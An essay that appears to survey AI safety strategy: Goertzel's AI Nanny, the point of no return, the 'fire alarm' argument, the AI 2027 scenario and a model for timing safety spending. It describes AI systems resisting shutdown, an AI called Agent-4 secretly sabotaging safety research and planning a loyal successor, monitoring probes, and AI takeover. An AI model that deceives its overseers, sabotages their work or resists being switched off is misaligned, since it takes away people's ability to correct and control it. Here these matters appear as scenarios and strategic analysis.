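The two works are harder to reconcile on who should hold power. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, while a Nanny would concentrate more power than any such group has ever had. Goertzel partly answered this by proposing that an open, international and democratic project build the Nanny. His later statements favour dispersed power. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Shapira introduces him as someone who supports open, decentralised AGI and opposes control by a few companies, governments or armies.

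### The circularity objection

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, and Anna Salamon raised the main objection in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a self-improving superintelligence safe. If so, the plan is circular, because to build a safe Nanny, people would first need the knowledge that it was meant to give them time to acquire.

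Goertzel's list of goals makes the objection plausible. The machine has to predict what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of, so that it can avoid actions most of them would oppose. It has to identify which ways of ending involuntary death people would find monstrous, and avoid those. It must also accept correction, a property that MIRI's researchers later struggled to describe even in theory. Because the machine would control the world's robots, an error in any of these respects could be as disastrous as an error in a superintelligence.

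A simple calculation shows how much depends on the overlap between the two problems. Suppose that unsafe AI will arrive in A years, that safe superintelligence requires T years of research, and that a Nanny requires a fraction s of this research, which people do first. The Nanny is ready in time only if sT is less than A. People need it only if T is greater than A, since otherwise they solve the whole problem before unsafe AI arrives. The Nanny therefore helps only when

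A < T < A/s.

If A is 30 years and s is 0.4, a Nanny helps when the whole problem takes between 30 and 75 years to solve. If s is 0.9, as Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection suggests, the range shrinks to between 30 and about 33 years. The time needed to build the Nanny narrows it further.

Goertzel had already answered a stronger form of the objection in 2011, when someone told him that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He found this wholly implausible, because keeping a machine's goals fixed while it redesigns itself raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and nobody can be sure what a machine vastly more intelligent than its makers will do. He considered a Nanny, by comparison, "merely" a very difficult engineering project. His reply to that claim is reasonable, but a Nanny could be easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence and still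 require most of the same knowledge.

His confidence also depended on the kind of AI that people would build. He expected AGI to come from systems like his own OpenCog, whose designers write down its goals explicitly. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be much harder if it copied the human brain and its designers poorly understood its inner workings. Today's language models do not copy the brain, but their designers understand them poorly, so the harder case is now the relevant one.

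Another dispute concerned whether the Nanny would want to keep power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that this applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, and a Nanny would have none. He added that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, not intelligence in general. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser answered that he had never thought the argument required competing AIs. He seems right, since resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal, with or without a rival. A machine told to prevent disease for 200 years has a reason to stop people from switching it off in the tenth year, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake.

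### Whether a weaker Nanny would do

A less capable Nanny might avoid the circle. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, describe four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version is a large AI, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge and models than on original reasoning. Another is an "AI police" made up of many narrow systems. Goertzel's own version is the most capable, and they agree that it would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They hope for a "Goldilocks' path", a system strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

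That path may be narrow. When critics asked how a Nanny would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works only if the Nanny is far more intelligent than the researchers it watches, so anyone proposing a weaker Nanny cannot use his answer. Goertzel and Pitt also explain that a simple watchman would struggle because AI researchers have no clear test that separates ordinary software from early progress towards AGI. A workshop of a dozen experts tried to devise such tests and reached no definitive conclusion.

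A weak system could monitor equipment instead of ideas. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide and thousands of large data centres and supercomputers. Software that tracks chips and electricity does not need to understand research or have human values. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on safe AI, argues that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it must decide what to learn and how to think. This problem applies to a machine powerful enough to plan its own investigations, but hardly to an alarm that reports unusual chip purchases.

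This kind of Nanny probably avoids the circularity, but it is mainly a tool for enforcing a ban that governments must first agree on. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a Nanny might be safer if its builders used neural networks too opaque for the Nanny to improve. That opacity would also make it harder for people to check what the Nanny was doing.

### A delay that nobody can end

A system able to stop every rival could also stop every attempt to replace it. Goertzel's only answer was "Oops" to the possibility that somebody would notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

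The list of goals gives people little protection against this. People can tell the Nanny that it is misreading its instructions, but they cannot dismiss it if it reads bad instructions correctly. Goertzel admitted that the machine might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded. The Nanny's duty to prevent threatening technologies could even cover the tools people would need to switch it off. By Collingridge's standards, it is about the least corrigible technology imaginable, since factories, homes and transport would all come to depend on it.

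A secret override would be worse than an honest mistake, because it would make its owner a permanent dictator. Goertzel thought the developers would have good reason not to include one, since other people might capture and torture them to obtain the password. But that danger also gives developers a reason to hide an override. His proposal for an open, international project is a better safeguard.

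Turchin and colleagues associate the Nanny with a future in which civilisation continues much as it is, with less disease and crime and more material goods, and they count this as acceptable. They also note that Bostrom classes anything below the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk, so on his view a permanent delay would be a catastrophe even if life were comfortable. A permanent delay under a kindly Nanny is clearly a smaller loss than human extinction. The objection to permanent delay is much stronger if the Nanny is harmful, or if unsafe AI was not close and people gave up control needlessly.

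### Other ways of holding AI back

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed proposals for action by society, external constraints on AIs, and safer internal designs. For the medium term, they thought the most promising were regulation, merging people with machines, confining AIs, building AIs that only answer questions, and deliberately giving AIs motivational weaknesses. They also stressed that making only some AIs safe is not enough, because others could still cause a catastrophe. This is the strongest argument for a Nanny.

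Turchin and colleagues compare methods that would affect every AI in the world. Bans by human institutions don't require a new ruling machine, but they depend on governments being able to agree on them and enforce them. The table compares the Nanny with some other methods.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and large computers | A global authority | Enough computers may already exist |
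| Destroying AI laboratories and electronics | A nuclear power willing to attack | Mass starvation is possible, and survivors could build AI again |
| Letting the first superintelligence suppress its rivals | A safe superintelligence | Other countries may attack before it is finished |
| Having many AIs police one another | A group of AIs stronger than any rogue | The AIs least concerned with human values may prevail |
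| Goertzel's Nanny | Near-global government and most of AI safety | People may be unable to undo a mistake |

The Nanny is more humane than destroying laboratories and covers more than confinement does, but it has more prerequisites than most alternatives. Its political requirements also conflict with the time needed to build it. Goertzel expected governments to cooperate once the dangers became more apparent. Turchin and colleagues think countries might give up their sovereignty after an AI-based computer virus had devastated infrastructure, or after a self-improving AI had failed spectacularly. If building a Nanny takes two decades, a project that begins after such an event may finish far too late. By 2019 they also feared that the chance for an international project might be lost, because many large companies had their own projects and hardware and published research were plentiful.

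### What people would have to know first

The Nanny's builders would not have to decide what the best long-term future is, or work out how a machine can keep its goals through an intelligence explosion, before the Nanny was running, since the delay is meant to give people time for those questions. But they would need to understand in advance anything they could not correct afterwards.

The builders of an AI Nanny would need good evidence that it would keep pursuing the intended goals after it gained power. Goertzel advised getting a feel for how a Nanny behaves before giving it too much control, and such trials would be useful. But a machine that behaves well while people can switch it off may behave differently once they can't, so its builders would have to understand why it behaves well. They would also need a tested way to remove it from power, even if it disagrees with their reasons.

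The builders would have to decide which research to allow. A Nanny that prevented all work on advanced AI would also prevent people from studying it, so the delay would have little option value. If Hanson was right that most useful safety work needs real systems to examine, people might learn little in 200 years without them. The Nanny would therefore have to permit experiments with dangerous AI under conditions already known to be secure.

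Finally, the handover needs a better condition than a date. After 200 years, Goertzel's Nanny would have to give control to a more intelligent AI, even if nobody knew how to make that AI safe. Its builders could instead require evidence of safety, but they would have to specify that evidence before the launch or trust the Nanny to judge it later. Specifying it before the launch would again be partly circular, because people who can say what would show that a superintelligence is safe have already done much of the research that the delay was supposed to make possible.

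## When it becomes too late: the point of no return

Any plan to delay or redirect AI has a latest date on which people can start it and still succeed. People planning careers in AI safety often look for this date by asking when an AI might take over the world. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that they should instead ask when we will reach the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. He thought it might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI or the world economy grows fast enough to double in four years.

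Suppose a student sets out on a ten-year path to a senior government post because she expects an AI to seize power in fifteen years. If the point of no return comes in eight years, her plan fails, even though the takeover is still seven years away. Kokotajlo noted that Ord had said much the same about catastrophes in general. Ord's example was climate change, where the harm comes so long after its cause that the time to prevent it ends well before the harm arrives.

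### How influence could run out early

Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI that it keeps isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to give it safe aims, other developers will soon have their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. Those developers will release an unsafe AI, which the cautious company could oppose only with another unsafe AI. The conquest of the world might still take years, but nobody could prevent it.

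In this example, rivals will launch an unsafe system on a certain date, so a remedy that takes four years works only if someone begins it at least four years earlier. Each remedy therefore has its own deadline, and the point of no return is the latest deadline among the remedies that would be enough. The table uses invented durations and assumes a launch in January 2032.

| Remedy | Time needed | Latest start |
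|---|---|---|
| Train a new generation of safety researchers | 8 years | January 2024 |
| Negotiate a treaty with inspections | 4 years | January 2028 |
| Pass and enforce a national law | 2 years | January 2030 |
| Persuade the rivals directly | 6 months | July 2031 |

The point of no return is July 2031 if the rivals would listen. It is January 2028, four years before the launch, if they would not and some of them are abroad, where a national law does not apply. Preparation can move that date later. If diplomats had already agreed on a method of inspection, they might need only one year for the treaty and could start as late as January 2031.

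In the second example, which does not require a superhuman machine, many limited AIs work throughout the economy and improve much faster than safety methods do. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their progress or keep them out of positions of power. This is Collingridge's entrenchment, and part of it was visible by 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI build-out was the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. Yet the same article quotes OpenAI researchers who wanted the race to slow down even though they earned money from it. Governments have also restricted profitable products before, including tobacco and leaded petrol, though usually decades after the first evidence of harm.

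In the third example, AI is good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions have better persuasion tools than the people worried about AI because they have more money and data. Public life becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take AI risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI fall out with one another or get worse at finding good plans. For this to happen, the tools must favour those who already have power, and defences against them must lag. It would be hard to detect, because the people affected would be less able to recognise the damage to their own judgement. The open argument about AI risk inside the leading companies in 2026 suggests that it had not happened by then.

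### Why there may be no fire alarm

If the deadline could come early, people need to know when to start. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that there will never be a "fire alarm", meaning a public sign, accepted by nearly everyone, that transformative AI is close.

He took the idea from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real students, and five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had responded as readily as the ones who were alone, someone would have responded in about 98% of the groups.

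The usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while watching the others, saw only calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who see smoke have better evidence of a fire than people who only hear an alarm. Yet the alarm is what gets them to leave, because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard it too, and nobody looks foolish for going.

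Yudkowsky predicted that signs of approaching AGI would appear but none would serve as an alarm, because people could dispute every sign short of a working AGI. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky was more impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because its methods were fairly general, but people could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

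Yudkowsky did not expect experts to give a reliable warning either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. Yudkowsky also thought AI researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their work felt with current tools, even though a graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do five years earlier.

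At one conference, he asked a panel that had mostly agreed AGI was very far off to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered tentatively. One example was scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. The best scores at the time were in the 50s and 60s, and within months a paper reported 70%.

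Some of his readers qualified the argument. One observed that a person rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 appears should always expect twenty more rolls, even just before the final roll. If AI progress is like this, forecasters who keep saying "decades" are not mistaken, but they cannot give any warning. But if innovation is gradual, as Hanson holds, the remaining distance should visibly shrink. Another reader, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, replied that seeing no sign of a secret AGI is at least weak evidence that there isn't one.

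Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation in 121 years, but every task in only 44. He took this as proof that the answers were not real estimates. A reader pointed out that the group asked about occupations had just given dates for several particular ones, which may have pushed their final answer later.

### ChatGPT and later signs

According to Yudkowsky, sceptics said they would believe AGI was near if they could see how to build it with their current tools, stopped finding their work difficult, or were very impressed by how intelligent an AI seemed in conversation. He expected these signs to come too late to be useful. After ChatGPT came out, one reader wrote that it seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it an AGI already.

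It changed public opinion without producing agreement. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site, lists other feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AIs have now done all of these, and few people took any of them as such a sign. Even people who worry about AI still disagree. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis does not believe that the critical period has begun, because current systems need far more data than humans to learn a skill and are poor at applying it elsewhere.

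Yudkowsky's main prediction has therefore held up, but he was wrong about who would speak out. He expected the heads of prestigious research groups to keep ridiculing fears of catastrophe almost until AGI arrived. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

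Two months earlier, AI agents in internal testing at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger without showing how close AGI is. Fortune (2026) reported widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies, whose staff wanted the government to step in. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

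Fear of embarrassment, which Yudkowsky considered the main obstacle, cannot explain this. Many insiders were by then willing to say publicly that the race was dangerous, but it continued because each company wanted the others to stop as well. A perfect fire alarm would not remove this obstacle, because companies that all agreed on the danger might still keep going if the first to stop would permanently lose its place in the race.

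As a partial remedy, another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people choose a somewhat arbitrary AI advance beforehand and practise responding to it, since they obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. AI companies later tried something similar with if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if an AI system shows a stated capability.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

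In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a decision made close to the point of no return. It describes an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

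By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human thinking speed, and they make a year's progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 is secretly working against the company and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 itself.

The company's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. When they add random noise to Agent-4, its safety research improves, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that monitor its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. The researchers have also deliberately trained other models to be hostile, and found that their methods would not reliably detect or remove such hostility. Their colleagues answer that the probes often give false alarms, and that even a hostile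 Agent-4 could do little harm under constant monitoring.

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee knows that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. Its members think sabotaging DeepCent would probably require military strikes, and that a treaty is unlikely at this stage. The chief executive proposes to give Agent-4 more safety training and continue at almost full speed. The two endings differ in whether the committee accepts this plan or slows down.

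Earlier decisions largely determine what the committee can do.

| Earlier choice | Effect in October 2027 |
|---|---|
| The government demands better security too late to stop China stealing Agent-2 in February | DeepCent is close behind |
| OpenBrain lets its AIs reason in long lists of numbers instead of English | Nobody can read Agent-4's thoughts |
| OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear of leaks | Few people inside can judge the evidence |
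| American diplomats do not take up China's interest in arms control | No treaty is ready |
| OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity | The company depends on the system it suspects |
| OpenBrain keeps its older models and earlier copies of Agent-4 | Staff can go back to Agent-3 and question the copies separately |

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to send messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, who question the copies in isolation. The copies contradict one another, which provides enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier to understand but makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

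By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain recovers only because the President has forced five American rivals to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. In January it has a safe model. The repair has taken about three months, and OpenBrain began with a two-month lead, so without the extra computing power the committee's correct vote might have come too late.

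In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and AIs take over by 2030. By Kokotajlo's definition, people pass the point of no return around the time of the vote, while they still appear to be in charge.

The story is useful for tracing how one choice limits the next, but it is not evidence that a real committee would vote to slow down. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for the likeliest way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another scenario the group published in January 2026, puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. It also departs from the ending in which OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's disloyalty and shuts it down. In a race that close, it would be much harder to spend three months on the repair unless the government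 could bind every company at once.

### How fast events have followed the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, found that progress in 2025 on the measures it could quantify had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the vote would come about forty-six months after the scenario's publication instead of thirty, moving it from October 2027 to February 2029.

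This calculation may make the delay look longer than it is. One of the measures was how much AI speeds up research, and the AI Futures Project said it had set the starting value for early 2025 too high. It had not yet seen a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The high starting value made real progress during 2025 look smaller by comparison.

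The *AI 2027* forecasts have moved in both directions. In July 2025, the median date for an AI that could match the best programmers was pushed back by a year and a half. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Anyone who relaxed after the first revision would have had to change plans again within a year.

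### What people can leave to later AIs

People who still have influence also have to decide what to use it on. Some would use it only to make sure that superintelligence is safe, then leave everything else to the superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this approach is only partly right.

The paper estimates how quickly research by AIs could grow. Each year, AIs become about 10 times more efficient to run, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends multiply the research AIs can do by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If this continues until AIs do as much research as people, the world could see a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

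Human deliberation would not speed up to match faster technological change. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Forethought compares this to living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Two kinds of problem therefore cannot wait for superintelligence to solve them. The first kind arrives before superintelligence does, as a new biological weapon might. The second kind can be solved only if people start before then, for example by reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power after AGI. Countries may sign a power-sharing agreement while each still fears losing the race, but a country that has already won has little reason to sign.

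Among other things, Forethought recommends:

- spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across several democracies
- building AI tools that help groups negotiate and make decisions
- removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using advanced AI
- starting to design laws on the rights of digital beings and on property in space.

The problems that can best wait are probably those that AIs can solve by reasoning or simulation, because Forethought expects progress in mathematics and computer science to accelerate most. Ord's preference for later work therefore holds only where future researchers, human or AI, will still have time to put their results into practice.

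Political decisions are harder to leave to AI systems. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI is better than the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task by February 2028. It gives the President three options: do nothing, race to overpower China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. A deal would have required trust between the governments, which the AI's advice, though good, does not create.

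Some of Forethought's recommendations would also remain more useful than others if the forecast behind them is wrong. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that early policies should focus on serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and be useful even if AI research is not automated soon. Spreading data centres across several countries meets these conditions fairly well. Property law for space is much more likely to suffer from the nearsightedness Ord describes, since nobody yet knows who will want to claim what.

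### A single date or a gradual loss

Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence might fade over several years and that the loss might already have begun. A critic replied in the essay's forum discussion that he had treated this gradual loss, the underlying reality, as an afterthought. An AI takeover would be a physical event with a definite date, the critic argued, but the date on which it becomes too late depends on what one imagines people could have done instead. By that standard, the critic wrote, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, and some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on AI safety.

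Kokotajlo answered that he meant to measure the loss from the influence people have now, so the point of no return could not already have passed. This answers the remark about 1960, but it can make the date depend on when someone calculates it. Suppose the influence of safety advocates halves every two years, and they count it as lost when only a tenth of today's level remains, which takes about 6.6 years. If they repeat the calculation two years later, starting from the influence they have left, they will get a date two years later. A steady decline has no natural cut-off, so only a sudden drop, such as the launch of an AI that nobody can switch off, would give everyone the same date.

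Another participant defended the idea as a simplified model. People have to deflect an approaching asteroid well before it hits, and a plan that ignores this is useless. The comparison is sound, but an asteroid has one path and the same deadline for everyone on Earth, whereas people lose influence over AI at different times. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation in July 2027, when the company already has the President's support, and they fail. British officials do not even know about the new models, because their agreement with OpenBrain covers only publicly released systems.

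Lost influence can also return. The leak in October gives Congress and the public some power over a project they had known little about, and in the real world the Hugging Face incident made it easier to argue for a slowdown. Yudkowsky would not have relied on this. His "law of continued failure" holds that a society that handles a danger very badly will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. The events of 2026 partly support him, since alarm within the companies did not by itself produce an agreement between them. But an accident or an election could matter without making the whole society competent, if it changes a few votes on a committee divided 6–4.

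The clearest evidence that the point of no return had passed would be a serious but failed attempt to stop AI. A company might order its staff to shut down a dangerous system and find that copies were running on computers it did not control. Or governments might agree on a halt, send inspectors and still fail to prevent further development. If leaders repeatedly saw strong proof of danger and did nothing, that would be weaker evidence, because they might be able but unwilling to act, and new leaders could decide differently.

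By July 2026, nobody had made the stronger kind of observation. That month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a new plan from the group behind *AI 2027*. The plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The group evidently believed that such a deal was still possible.

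People would probably recognise the point of no return only after passing it, because confirming it would mean ruling out every remedy, including those that nobody has tried. A single successful intervention would be enough to show that it had not come. The deadlines for particular remedies are easier to monitor. For example, a diplomat can work out that too little time remains to negotiate a treaty, even if nobody knows when every other option will be gone.

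## How fast to spend a fund when the arrival date is unknown

A foundation that wants transformative AI to go well can spend its money now, or invest it and spend more later. If it spends everything within a few years and AI takes thirty, nothing will be left when researchers know best what to do. If it saves and AI comes in five years, most of the money will have done no good. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put this choice into equations and used a computer to search for the best schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. By their estimate, funders were spending at most 3%.

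### The model

A single funder controls all the money meant for making AGI safe, and divides it each year between research, influence and saving. Research means technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe models. Influence means some control over how developers build AGI, whether through personal connections or through laws. If M is the money in the fund, R the stock of research, I the stock of influence, and x and y the yearly spending on research and influence, then with Cook's best guesses filled in the yearly changes are

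dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 · R^b − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I.

In the first equation, the fund grows at a rate r and shrinks by whatever the funder spends. The rate starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on American shares.

In the second equation, the exponent 0.3 means that doubling the research budget produces only 23% more research that year, which penalises sudden bursts of spending. Leaving aside interest and decay, a funder who spends $100 million a year for ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends $1 billion in a single year. The last term removes 3% of the stock each year as old work becomes irrelevant. The term R^b allows for research becoming cheaper as it accumulates (if b is positive) or running into bottlenecks that few people can clear (if b is negative). Cook and Corlouer were unsure which effect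 is stronger and set b to zero. When they tried positive and negative values, faster spending was optimal in both cases. They could not yet explain the result for negative b, the case that resembles serial depth.

Having some influence makes it easier to get more, because people trust those with a good reputation, but half of it disappears in under three years as favoured companies lose ground to others. The factor c, which represents competition, was 1 in 2015, had fallen to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when the same spending buys a fiftieth of the influence it did in 2015.

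Research and influence together give preparedness, S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3).

The formula gives a higher preparedness when research and influence are balanced. A hundred units of research with no influence give a preparedness of about 18, whereas fifty units of each give 50. Cook thought the problem was mainly technical, but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing the developers.

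The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given time depends on preparedness at that time:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steepest at S₀, where success has a 50% chance, and nearly flat again once success is almost certain. The number l sets how steep it is. Finally, the funder wants to make the following total as large as possible:

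U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt.

For each year, the calculation multiplies the chance of success by p(t), the probability that AGI arrives that year, and by a discount factor, then adds up the results. The discount is 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, so a success in 2100 is worth 21% of one in 2022.

### How much to spend

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement in U over a funder who always spends 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

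| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

The improvements are proportional, so a 15% improvement would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. In every case the money goes about equally to research and influence. Cook and Corlouer assumed a starting fund of $4 billion, so the middle cell means spending nearly $500 million in the first year.

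A later arrival always lowers the best spending rate. A harder problem raises the rate if AGI is likely by 2030 but lowers it if AGI is likely around 2050. The effect of difficulty reverses because of the S-shaped curve, as the settings for the three levels of difficulty show.

| Difficulty | Chance of success with 2022's preparedness | Gain from one more unit now | Gain from one unit at the steepest point | Units needed to reach a 50% chance |
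|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 3.8 points | 5 points | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.2 points | 1.25 points | 64 |

When safety is easy, a unit of preparedness is worth nearly as much now as it ever will be, so a funder has little reason to wait. When safety is hard, the first units achieve almost nothing, and a unit bought near the level where preparedness helps most is worth more than six times as much. A funder with decades should therefore let the money grow until it can pay for both the early units and the more valuable ones that follow, but a funder with eight years doesn't have time for that and has to start buying at once. Fund size matters for the same reason, because a rich funder can reach the more valuable units right away, while a poor one must save first.

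Saving can be right even when AGI is probably close. Cook and Corlouer found this in a case with a median arrival date of 2030 and a present chance of success of only 0.1%. The funder in effect gives up on early arrival and prepares for the possibility that AGI comes late. This works only if other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime, the funder can reach the steep part of the success curve within a few decades, and influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. But if research cannot replace influence and influence is quickly getting more expensive, a funder should spend heavily now, even with a median of 2050. Cook and Corlouer thought this case deserved more study because the opportunity expires.

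### Money kept for a warning

The main results assume that no warning comes. Cook and Corlouer also considered a fire alarm, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder can then spend 10% of the fund over the last six months, U rises by 36%, and if it can spend 20% over the last year, U rises by 56%. The prospect of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it. Cook and Corlouer later guessed that the prospect of useful last-minute spending works like having a larger fund.

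The 36% and 56% figures are among the least reliable in the model. Cook expected money to be of little use in the final months, when perhaps only a few people inside the leading company could do useful research, and therefore lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. A reviewer pointed out that the effect of this change depends on the unit of money. If $400 million is entered as 400 (millions), the lower exponent cuts the result from 6.0 to 1.3, as intended. If it is entered as 0.4 (billions), the result rises from 0.76 to 0.96, and spending in a panic looks better than spending calmly. Cook replied that the model uses millions and that the main results include no alarm. The table of spending rates is therefore unaffected, but those two figures still depend on a badly built part of the model. They also assume an alarm that funders believe, and Yudkowsky had argued that none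 would come.

### How far to trust the schedule

The model has about forty adjustable numbers. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes estimating each, "sometimes no more". In late November 2022, he drew nearly all of them at random from ranges he thought plausible and looked for a spending schedule that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. The calculation used few samples, but it is probably the better guide for someone unsure of the inputs. It supports spending moderately more than 3% a year, but far less than 35%.

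Cook and Corlouer thought the model's greatest weakness was that it leaves out other people's research. If universities and companies do a great deal of safety work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. They also assumed that spending does not affect when AGI arrives, although some influence goes towards laws that would delay it, and that safety work neither speeds up AI nor benefits from it. The program is also not guaranteed to find the best schedule.

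One reader thought that lowering standards far enough to spend at the recommended rates would be a terrible idea, and tried to work out which assumption was responsible. The model assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly less useful than the one before. In reality, funders may already be paying for everything that looks worthwhile, and a movement that spends carelessly may get a reputation for waste. The reviewer who found the problem with units questioned the assumption of a single funder. When donors respond to one another, one who expects the others to spend early has more reason to wait. Cook thought a single funder was a fair approximation because the main donors share a goal.

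In a second version of the model, the funder holds a stock of capacity, meaning skills, people and trust. It can use this up on urgent work such as applying safety ideas to current systems or asking developers for favours. Only about 37% of such work is still useful after two years. The best plan is to build capacity first and use it heavily near arrival, much as Ord advised in 2014. If the median arrival date is 2030, the funder should use up 5% to 10% of its capacity each year, and with later medians at most about 3%. Cook and Corlouer presented this version as further support for faster spending, but it gives rather little support for the later medians.

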